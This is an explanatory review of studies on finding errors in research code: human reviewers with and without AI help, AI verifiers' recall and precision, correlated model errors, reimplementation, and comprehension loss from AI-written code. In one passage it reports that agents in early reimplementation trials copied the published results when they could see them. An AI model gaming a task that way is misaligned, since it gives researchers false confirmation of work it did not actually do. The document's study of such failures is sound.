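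Each team had to reproduce a few of the study's results, look for coding errors, and propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a conclusion holds up. The organisers used studies with errors they had already found but not yet made public. Some errors were in the data preparation, such as wrongly merged tables. In one study, a variable for whether a person was "of color" was zero both for people recorded as white and for people recorded as "other". Other errors were in the analysis, such as standard errors or control variables that didn't match the article.

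| Average per team | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes taken, if successful | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

An error was major if it could, in theory, affect the claim the study was testing. After adjusting for the study, the software and team make-up, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that assisted teams found 1.02 fewer major errors than human-only teams (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74 fewer). AI-led teams found 1.34 fewer than human-only teams (0.66 to 2.02). The differences in minor errors could easily be due to chance; for example, the interval for assisted teams runs from 0.46 fewer to 1.08 more.

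The evidence for the gap in major errors is weaker than it first appears. Without the adjustments, the p-value is 0.049. Human-only teams found an average of 1.7 major errors with a standard deviation of 2.6, so a few very successful teams probably account for much of the lead. When Brodeur and colleagues compared the share of known errors that each team missed, assisted teams did only about four percentage points worse than human-only teams, a difference that chance could explain.

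These events took place between February and November 2024, and the teams used ChatGPT with GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the result for the AI-led teams is out of date. ChatGPT could run only Python, while the studies used Stata or R, so people had to run code for it when its own attempts failed. Coding agents now run both Stata and R themselves, and Claude Code scored about 80% in each on the World Bank's coding test. The comparison between human-only and AI-assisted teams is less dated, because it depends partly on how people direct their attention when they have help.

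### Why the assisted teams may have found less

People may miss errors when an AI helps them because they rely on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much and discount information that contradicts it. In a randomised experiment it cites, with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

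Assisted teams that sent fewer prompts than the median found fewer errors, both major and minor, although the differences were not statistically significant. If reliance on ChatGPT explained the gap in major errors, the teams that used it most should have found the fewest. Assisted teams also reported no more false errors than human-only teams, so there is little sign that they copied down errors ChatGPT had invented. But the number of prompts is a crude measure of reliance, because a team that asks one question, is told the code looks fine and stops searching has relied on ChatGPT completely.

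Time spent on prompting doesn't explain much either. Assisted teams took 11 minutes longer on average to reproduce the results and 20 minutes longer to find their first major error. Both differences could easily be due to chance and are small in a seven-hour day. Prompting may have taken more time later, which these figures wouldn't show. In focus groups in April 2025, assisted participants said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the recorded times show no speedup.

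The data best fit the explanation that AI-assisted teams searched more narrowly. They found almost exactly as many errors in data preparation as human-only teams did. But they found 0.60 fewer errors in the regression analysis (the interval runs from 1.26 fewer to 0.06 more) and 0.34 fewer transcription errors, such as a result of −0.034 that the article prints as 0.034. A team has to compare the article with the output to find a transcription error, and it may do less of that when it is busy discussing the code with ChatGPT. However, the estimates are imprecise, and Brodeur and colleagues did not record where the teams looked.

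Teams may also have differed in effort, because each knew which condition it was in. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that skilled programmers may have tried harder without AI, and that assisted teams may have left some of the responsibility to ChatGPT. The software mattered too, as human-only teams working in Stata found significantly more major errors than any other group. The experiment used only 12 studies, so the size of the gap may depend heavily on which ones the organisers picked.

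Practice with AI may help. AI-assisted teams with more AI experience seemed to find errors sooner than human-only teams and to find a larger number of minor errors, but there were too few such teams to be sure.

### Reviewers who start from an AI's comments

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recorded where reviewers looked. They planted 48 issues in 12 short programs, avoiding obvious ones such as bugs that crash the program, and asked 29 professional developers to review them. Some reviews started from scratch, some from comments by GPT-4, and some from comments that covered every planted issue. The researchers wrote this last set themselves but told the developers it was automatically generated.

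Developers who worked alone found a median of 50% of the planted issues. With GPT-4's comments they also found 50%, although the comments already covered 42% on average. If they had also found half of the remaining 58%, they would have reached about 71%. That estimate is optimistic, because people and models probably find the same easy issues. Even so, the developers added very little to what GPT-4 had found.

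Developers who started from GPT-4's comments also looked at less of the code. Across 24 reviews in each condition, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone. They reported more issues on average, 11.8 compared with 7.7, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two independent developers rated the severity of the additional issues GPT-4 raised at an average of 1.6 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.2 for the planted issues. GPT-4 also missed a serious bug in a program for converting numbers, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

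Reviews took 56 minutes on average with GPT-4's comments and 42 without them, though the difference was not statistically significant. The developers were about equally confident either way. The study is small, and its results are compatible with the comments having either halved or doubled the odds of finding a given issue.

Developers who received the complete set of comments typically reported all the planted issues, twice the share found by developers working alone. This suggests that a reviewer who starts from an AI's comments will find roughly what the AI found, so the benefit depends on how good the AI is. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might well help people find more issues than they would alone. However, the comments in the complete set were all correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether developers would have rejected convincing false ones.

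Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before reading the AI's comments. They did not test this order, but it should preserve whatever the reviewer would have found alone. For the refusal experiment, the researcher would write down their own doubts about the scorer before asking a model for its list. People may not like working this way. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at a Swedish company who tried two review tools generally preferred the one that gave them the AI's review at the start.

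*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted only 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI agents, a significantly lower share than for changes suggested by people. But rejecting an AI's bad suggestions is a different skill from noticing what it missed. In a company survey reported in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), one respondent worried that reviewers would ignore problems the AI hadn't mentioned because "the bot would have written it".

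Comments can also direct people's attention to places they would otherwise skip. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 85 participants, in which existing review comments helped people find particular kinds of bugs they would have missed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the code. One wrote that a human reviewer would not have done so, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong. In another assessment, a scientist confirmed from the code that a paper had a data leak. These individual remarks don't establish a detection rate, but they suggest that reviewers who would never have read the code can benefit from an AI's comments on it and lose nothing by starting from them.

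Labelling code as AI-written seems to matter less. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked people's eyes while they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines with planted faults. Reviewers spent more time on sections labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool, but did not examine them more closely. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), telling reviewers that the programmer had used AI did not bias their ratings of the code, but the programmer's job title did. Reminding reviewers that an agent wrote the code is therefore unlikely to improve their reviews much.

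There is still little evidence on people working with current models. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written code.

### How much people find without help

Unaided reviewers are a weak safeguard too. The developers who found half of the planted issues were reviewing small programs that needed no specialist knowledge. Most of the issues, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, affected how easy the code would be to maintain. Only 22% of the issues in the Java programs and 36% in the Python programs were faults in what the code did. So the 50% figure is a poor guide to how often a reviewer would notice a silent error in an experiment.

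Brodeur and colleagues' experiment is closer to research work, and its detection rates are much lower. Teams missed about 85% of the known errors on average. The adjusted differences between the conditions imply that human-only teams missed roughly 78%, even though finding errors was one of their three tasks and they had most of a day. Peer reviewers in the medical study described earlier did only slightly better, finding 2.6 of nine planted errors on average.

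Many published papers also contain errors. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) found coding errors in about a quarter of 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals, not counting minor problems such as missing packages. Rerunning the original code still reproduced more than 85% of the results.

Longer code probably makes errors harder to find. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, reviewers' odds of finding a given issue were about an eighth as high in a set of text-handling functions (426 lines in Python and 509 in Java) as in a maze generator (75 and 164 lines). A reviewer with a 50% chance of finding an issue in the maze generator would have about a 12% chance in the longer program. Length may not fully explain the difference, because the programs and their planted issues differed in other ways. Reviewers were no worse at finding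 issues in a to-do list program of about 200 lines than in the maze generator.

The order of the files also matters. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 people reviewed changes that affected several files. Reviewers were more likely to find a bug if its file came early in the list. A researcher should therefore open the scorer and the loss mask first, instead of reviewing an agent's files in alphabetical order.

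Reading speed is harder to assess, because neither Tufano and colleagues' experiment nor the nine earlier ones they list was designed to vary it. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, programs averaged about 250 lines and unaided reviews took 42 minutes on average. That is about six lines a minute, including time spent running the program and writing comments, and developers working at that pace missed half of the planted issues. A 1,500-line project would take them more than four hours, so someone who skims it in 20 minutes is reading about 12 times as fast.

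## How far can other AI models do the checking?

People miss most of the errors in research code, with or without an AI's help. One alternative is to leave the search to a model, which can read a whole project in minutes. Two numbers describe how well such a checker works. Recall is the share of the real errors that it finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real errors. If a project contains ten errors and a checker makes twelve reports, six of them correct, its recall is 60% and its precision is 50%. High recall means little by itself, because a checker that flags every line has a recall of 100%.

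### How much the best checkers find

Early results were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of any model's reports counted as correct.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) describe much faster progress in *Verifying the Verifiers*. In early 2026, their project used AI to write 1,000 economics papers about the effects of government policies, too many to check by hand. They then wrote CRED, a codebook of types of research error, and measured what share of such errors various AI verifiers found. The first reasoning models, from about 18 months earlier, found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found about 83%, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half the errors also fell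 by a factor of about 90 in a year.

The 99% recall applies to papers with a single known error. Recall was lower for papers with more than one, and an agent's experiment could easily have several. The benchmark doesn't count errors outside its codebook. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also measured precision by having an expert judge the reports, but only for an older model, Codex 5.5, so the benchmark doesn't show how many false alarms come with the 99% recall.

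Recall is much lower for errors that earlier tests missed. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write Python functions and kept 110 that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of these in a single reading. Eight readings together caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions. A researcher whose agent has already run and fixed its code is in a situation closer to this one than to the CRED benchmark, although the functions were only a few lines long.

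### Why many alarms are false

Suppose 100 of 1,000 analyses are wrong. A checker finds 99% of the wrong ones but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It flags 99 wrong analyses and 90 sound ones, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is just 52%. Only one of the 811 analyses it passes is wrong, so a pass is strong evidence that an analysis is sound.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of analyses that are wrong before anyone checks them. If only 10 of the 1,000 are wrong, the same checker raises about 10 true alarms and 99 false ones, and its precision falls to 9%.

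In two experiments, reviewers flagged more than the assumed 10% of sound work. Dong cites one in which AI reviewers almost always found the flaws planted in statistical scripts but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. In Dong's own test on scientific code, a single reading flagged 61.7% of the faulty programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. With 100 wrong analyses in 1,000, the rates from Dong's test would give 62 true alarms and 178 false ones.

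Some apparent false alarms are real errors that had gone unnoticed. In another of Dong's tests, the AI auditor flagged 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be sound. Dong read all 12 flags and found that eight were correct about mistakes in how the test reports were built, such as a unit label that contradicted the documentation. Anyone who measures a checker's false alarm rate should read the flags on supposedly sound cases before counting them as false alarms.

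The base rate falls as more people check their work before sharing it. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Tim Gehrunger, Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that an AI found a major error in 5.95% of 656 new mathematics papers from before August 2026 and 1.46% of 137 from August and September. A major error is one that forces the authors to rework a central claim. Many of Gehrunger's colleagues say they now run drafts through an AI model before posting them. The later rate represents only two papers, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If both rates are right, the checker in the example above would have a precision of 39% on the earlier papers and 13% on the later ones.

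Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the verifiers' confidence scores were too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person could skip. This suggests that researchers may not be able to separate true alarms from false ones by looking only at those the checker is most sure about.

### From controlled tests to real code

Samsonau (2026), in *scicode-lint*, measured how a checker's performance changes outside controlled tests. The checker looks for 66 mistakes in scientific Python code, such as scaling the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Claude models wrote a detailed question for each mistake in advance, and a small model with 8 billion parameters answers each question about the user's code. The small model runs on the user's own computer and takes one to three minutes per file.

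On the tool's own test files, its answers were right 97.7% of the time. Other tests gave lower figures.

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 AI-written scripts with 148 planted bugs | 58% | 85% |
| Public notebooks: preprocessing before the split | 65% | 100% |
| Public notebooks: tuning on the test set | 80% | 18% |
| Code from 38 published papers | 62% | Not measured |
| Code from 35 held-out papers | 54% | Not measured |

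People had labelled the errors in the notebooks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the findings in the papers' code. Samsonau improved the questions using the 38 papers and looked at the 35 held-out papers only afterwards, so 54% is the fairest estimate for new code.

Samsonau attributes the fall in precision to the variety of real code, which uses abstractions and library features that short test files lack. The tool also raises more false alarms when it reads a fragment without the rest of the program. One question is about GPU calculations that give slightly different results each time. At first it led the model to flag all GPU code, including scripts that only ran an already trained model. Limiting the question to scripts that train a model removed many of these alarms.

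The base rate also explains part of the fall. Each of the 66 mistakes has at least three faulty and three correct test files, but any one mistake is rare in real code. Running 66 questions on each of the 119 files from the first set of papers makes about 7,900 checks. These checks produced 137 findings, and Sonnet rejected 45 of them, which is a third of the findings but only about 0.6% of the checks.

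Removing false alarms can also remove valid findings. Over three rounds of improvement, the number of invalid findings fell from 408 to 45, but the number of valid ones also fell by more than a quarter, from 116 to 85.

The tool did worst on the kinds of mistakes an alignment researcher would most want it to catch. In the first set of papers, it reported 21 "critical" problems, such as data leakage, but only five were valid. In the held-out papers, 11% of the model-training mistakes it reported were real. A larger model might do better, since Samsonau chose the smallest one that worked.

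### The 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced that an audit of 50,000 papers with Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics research. Durrett (2026) replied, in *In defense of astrophysics*, that nearly all of the papers had only been screened for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and that this shallow screening found very little. The 872 errors came from a detailed check of 659 papers, an average of about 1.3 major errors per paper.

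Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the errors that the audit reported in papers Torrey knew. The first was that a 2015 paper supposedly overstated how well its simulations of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and did not consider it an error. The audit's suggested correction was barely readable and relied heavily on a calibration that astronomers generally avoid. Torrey had no obvious reason to defend the paper, since he had co-written one of the papers that the audit listed as criticising it. He also disputed the fourth error, which was about whether a method for simulating supernovae conserves momentum.

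Durrett concludes that many of the 872 listed errors are the AI's mistakes. That may be right, but a handful of examples, chosen because an expert knew the papers, can't show what share of the list is wrong. Experts would have to check a random sample to estimate that share.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) took this approach with a GPT-5 checker for machine learning papers. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 83.2%, so its true precision is probably between 79% and 87%. That is much higher than the astrophysics examples suggest, perhaps because the checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as a claim that contradicts the reported results. Whether a simulation "matches" observations is a matter of judgement, so if a checker reports such cases as errors, people will disagree about them, and reading the paper won't settle the disagreement.

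Flags are easier to settle in mathematics, where a person can often work through the disputed step. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five, including one in a proof from his own 2023 paper. Five is a small number, but each flag came with a specific step to check. Researchers can similarly require a checker of experiment code to include in each report an input on which the code gives the wrong answer. They can then settle the report by running the code on that input.

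### Checkers with the same blind spots

A second checker helps most if it misses different errors from the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same errors, together they still miss 20%. If the second misses half of the errors that the first missed, together they miss 10%.

Repeated readings by one model are far from independent. If each reading in Dong's first experiment had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each faulty function, eight readings would have caught about 60% (1 − 0.893⁸). They caught 30.0%, because the model kept finding the same faults and missing the others. Extra readings also add false alarms. Pooling 20 readings by models from three families raised the share of faulty functions caught to 48.2%, but those readings also flagged 36.0% of the correct functions.

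Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched only a third of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. After adjusting for other features, two models from the same company agreed more often by only about two percentage points in the first collection and seven in the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

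These figures measure how often models choose the same wrong answer, so they don't show how often two code reviewers would miss the same bug. They are more relevant when a researcher asks two models for a number and treats agreement as confirmation. They also matter for evaluations that use a model as judge. Kim and colleagues found that a judge using its own answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked wrong answers as right when they matched its own.

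Having the second model work in a different language makes its errors slightly more independent. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate descriptions of programming tasks into formal specifications that a computer can compare. When two specifications in the same language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. With two different languages, the rates fell to 21.9% and 5.7%. A researcher could similarly ask for a second analysis in R when the first is in Python, but the benefit is likely to be modest.

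*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined how models verify their own engineering simulations and sorted the failures into six types. One is "non-independent verification", in which the tests share the code's assumptions. Another is changing the code without retesting it. Tests that a model writes for its own code can still be useful. In Leith's Extractor project, the test suite Claude wrote caught many of Claude's errors.

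Dong compared a model reviewing its own code with one from another company. On scientific code written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Haiku's recall was 46.9 percentage points lower than GPT-5.6 Terra's. Haiku is a weaker model and ran with different settings, so this gap isn't good evidence that models can't see their own mistakes. In Dong's first experiment, a stronger Claude model also blocked far fewer of the faulty functions than Terra did. But when Dong counted every problem the models mentioned, however minor they had rated it, the Claude model found more than Terra (59.1% compared with 34.5%). It had noticed many of the faults but hadn't rated them as serious. A researcher may therefore lose correct reports by asking only for serious problems, though asking for every problem will produce more false alarms to read.

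### Rewriting the analysis without the original code

In reimplementation, a new agent redoes the analysis from the data and the written methods alone. The advantage is that the agent can't be misled by the original code, because it never sees it.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code*, by Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 48 social science papers from their methods. Other researchers had already rerun the original code for these papers successfully. A model extracted the methods from each paper and blanked out the numbers in its tables. An agent then had to write new Python scripts to fill in the tables, without access to the paper, the original code or the results. This separation was necessary because agents in early trials often copied the published results when they could see them.

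The best combination was GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, an open-source agent program. Its coefficients had the same sign as the published ones 91% of the time, and more than 80% of them fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. Three other combinations, including Claude Code with Opus 4.6, matched the sign about 85% of the time. Guessing that every coefficient was positive would have been right 68% of the time. The best combination left about a fifth of the coefficients blank, and these figures don't count the blanks. It took about 35 minutes and $7.54 per paper.

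Another AI agent compared the new code with the original to find the cause of each disagreement. The most common cause was that the paper had left out or misdescribed something the original code did. For example, one paper didn't state which number in the data stood for Democrats. Claude Code guessed 100, and the OpenCode agent correctly guessed 200. The second most common cause was mistakes by the reimplementing agents. A disagreement therefore often points to a gap in the specification. In the refusal experiment, a second agent might leave out requests that timed out while the first counted them as refusals. The difference between their results would show the researcher that the instructions didn't cover timeouts.

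A single disagreement is weak evidence of a bug. When Kohler and colleagues reran the process on 20 papers, more than 80% of the tables kept roughly the same overall accuracy, but about half of the individual coefficients differed by a statistically significant amount between two runs of the same agent. The researcher should run the reimplementation several times. If the new versions agree with each other but not with the original, the original is worth checking closely. If they all differ, the description is probably too vague.

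### Which checks to give to a model

Ordinary programs do some checks better than any model. Dong created short reports on scientific calculations with planted errors, and tables of scientific data with faults such as mixed units and swapped columns. Dong then tested an AI auditor and fixed checks, which are programs that apply explicit rules, on each set.

| Cases | Flagged by fixed checks | Flagged by the AI auditor |
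|---|---|---|
| 49 reports that contradicted their own files | 49 | 49, with the fixed checks' findings in its prompt |
| 25 reports with the same wrong value in every file | 0 | 23 |
| 74 sound reports | 0 | 12 |
| 140 faulty data tables | 92 | 65 |
| 140 clean data tables | 0 | 4 |

The fixed checks traced each number in a report to its source, so they caught every mismatch but accepted wrong values that appeared consistently in all the files. The AI auditor usually caught these errors by working out the answer from the code. In one case, the report gave a value of 1,000 and the auditor calculated that it should be 1. But two of the auditor's 23 flags relied on wrong calculations. The method also only works for programs small enough for a model to trace step by step, so nobody could use it to recalculate the 85% in the refusal experiment.

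The two approaches complemented each other best on the data tables, where together they flagged 112 of the 140 faulty ones. The AI auditor noticed that three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres could not have a mean radius of 1.6 picometres. Someone had converted that one value to another unit. But the auditor missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which a single line of code can find. Ordinary code should therefore handle row counts, duplicates, missing values and number tracing. An agent can write these checks, and the researcher can test them on data with a planted fault.

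Models are more useful for searching an analysis for known types of error, noticing values that make no sense given the documentation, and reimplementing an analysis from its description. They are less dependable at comparing a paper with its code. Dong cites a benchmark in which the best models found only 46.7% of real discrepancies between the two.

The auditor's instructions make a large difference. When Dong's auditor received a whole research problem along with code for one step of it, eight readings flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes because the code didn't solve the rest of the problem. Telling the auditor which step the code was meant to perform reduced this to 36.0%, but also reduced recall from 87.7% to 72.8%. In the experiment with short functions, adding one sentence telling the auditor to look for what the visible tests didn't cover raised the number of faulty functions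 it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. The added sentence may also have increased false alarms, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

A person still has to judge which of an AI verifier's objections are valid. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for economic theory, describes a verifier that flagged work for harmless differences in convention and for lacking generality it didn't need. A person had to separate these objections from the valid ones, and the paper does not measure how often that person made mistakes. A tired researcher who has already dismissed 20 spurious objections may well dismiss a valid one.

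The researcher also has to supply the specification. Of the 110 faulty functions, 57 were not flagged by any of the first three model families that Dong tested. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of those 57 cases, the written description didn't determine the correct output. With more readings or a better model, a checker may sometimes guess the intended output, but it can't reliably detect violations of a requirement that nobody wrote down.

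## Does reviewing code build less understanding than writing it?

People seem to understand code less well when an AI writes it for them, but the evidence comes from small experiments, mostly with students and software developers. Four of the six experiments below found this effect, and two found no clear difference. All six compared using AI with using little or no AI, so they are weaker evidence about how much people learn from careful review.

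### Why writing might teach more

Writing code forces a person to make decisions. Whoever writes the scorer in the refusal experiment has to decide what to do with an empty reply, and will probably remember that replies can be empty. Someone who reads the finished scorer has to work out what the writer decided and why. If the scorer doesn't handle empty replies, the reader has to think of them without seeing them in the code.

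*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) describes code comprehension as building a mental model of a program. Beginners tend to build theirs from individual lines, while experienced programmers recognise familiar patterns and work down from the overall structure. Nobody can inspect a mental model directly, so experiments measure comprehension by how well a person can explain the code, predict what it does, correct it or extend it.

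Understanding one piece of code is different from having the general skill to write code like it. A researcher may know exactly which tokens an agent's loss mask includes but be unable to write a mask for another model, and an expert who could write one in minutes may never have read the agent's version.

Some researchers use the term "cognitive debt" for a lack of understanding that causes trouble later. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) defines a person's cognitive debt as not understanding a software system well enough for a specific task. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies the term to teams that lose their shared understanding of a system.

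The debt metaphor dates from 1992, when the programmer Ward Cunningham used it for saving time by releasing immature code and doing the postponed work later. Suppose a researcher accepts an agent's evaluation code unread in March, and in June a colleague asks why 30 requests are missing from the results. The researcher now has to learn the code, which may take more time than they saved. If the result was right and nobody needs to explain or change the code, the researcher never has to do that work.

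### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help gets in the way of learning a skill. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with Trio and could search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution. All 52 then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

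According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). It was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

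Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and fixed them. The median number of errors was three in the group without AI and one in the group with it. Some errors, such as starting an operation without waiting for its result, involved ideas that the quiz tested. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, which suggests that solving problems teaches more than typing.

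The quiz covered the library, not the code participants had just produced, so it measured a general skill. Participants took it minutes after the tasks, and nobody knows whether the gap would last. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told participants to finish as fast as possible, which may have encouraged some of them to have the AI do the whole task.

### Answering questions about one's own code

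Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some students, chosen at random, used a coding agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. Each student then took an unannounced quiz of 12 questions, which another model had written about that student's code.

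| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two versions is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Averaged over the four types, the agent group scored about 67% and the chatbot group about 84%. Agent users were not much better than chance at recognising their own code.

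The two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change to the code (last row), which makes the result less worrying for researchers. Someone checking an experiment often needs to make such predictions, such as how the refusal rate would move if timeouts no longer counted as refusals, but rarely needs to remember the exact wording of a line. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not how its code worked. The gap on questions about the purpose of a piece of code is harder to dismiss.

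The students then had 20 minutes to add new features, this time with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues' analysis suggests that agent users' weaker understanding of their code cancelled out the advantage of starting with more complete code.

*More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues) found a smaller gap among 69 people, including eight software engineering researchers and 14 professional developers. Each person did one programming task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI. After each task, they answered questions about their code, which they could look at while answering. The median score was 87.5% with AI and 100% without, a difference of one answer given about eight questions per task.

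The median task was also more complete with AI (84%, compared with 35% without it), so participants probably had more code to answer questions about.

### Finding planted faults

Oertel and colleagues' experiment comes closer to what a researcher does when checking an experiment. They recruited 38 participants, a mix of students, university staff and professional developers, and 35 finished. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone, produced another with a chat assistant (Qwen3-32B), and only read the task description for a third. Both finished methods had to pass tests. The experimenters then planted four faults in each of them, such as a reversed condition or an off-by-one number, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code.

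| | Self-written | Generated | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault found (adjusted) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

Adjusted for skill, task and order, the time participants needed per fault was 22% lower in code they had written themselves than in generated code, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 38%. They needed 52% less time per fault in generated code than in unseen code, and this difference was much more certain. Producing a method with the assistant therefore taught people a good deal about it, though probably less than writing it themselves would have.

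Time may explain part of the gap. Participants took about 25 minutes on average to write a method alone and about 15 with the assistant, so they had spent about ten more minutes with the code they wrote themselves before the search began. A fairer test of reviewing would give people those ten minutes to study the generated code. In this study, ten participants said they had checked it only superficially, and one described moving on once the tests passed.

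Memory also helped. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in self-written methods and 34% of those in generated ones. The experimenters had created the faults by changing working code, so anyone who remembered the original could spot the change. A researcher would seldom have this advantage, because a silent error in an experiment is usually there from the start. A researcher who forgot about timeouts while writing a scorer may well forget about them again when rereading it, and someone new to the code might do better.

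### Two experiments without a clear difference

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students an existing web application of 3,818 lines. The students added one feature without AI and then a similar one with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. With Copilot, they completed the first part of the task in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. On questions about the application, they scored 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59).

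Every student worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they started using Copilot. That familiarity should have raised their second score and may have hidden some harm from Copilot, though tiredness could have lowered the score. Ten of the 15 said Copilot had not helped them understand the code. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution but did poorly on the questions.

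In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), 21 students added user registration to an online shop with a 247-file codebase. Eleven could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and the other ten had only ordinary web resources. The students then drew a diagram of the system and answered questions about it. The average comprehension score was 0.59 out of 1 with AI and 0.62 without.

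With so few students, that near-tie is weak evidence that AI does no harm. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 0.25 lower with AI to about 0.20 higher. That range includes a gap as large as the one in Balepur and colleagues' experiment.

The type of task may also explain why these two experiments found a smaller effect. Both used large programs that other people had written, so even the students without AI had to learn mostly by reading. In the experiments that asked people about their own code, the people without AI had written it themselves. Much research code resembles the large programs, because an agent's script often uses a training library that the researcher didn't write and hasn't read in full.

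### Ways of working with AI

Some people in the AI groups learned far more than others. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
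| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Left all the code to the assistant | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then left the code to the assistant | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

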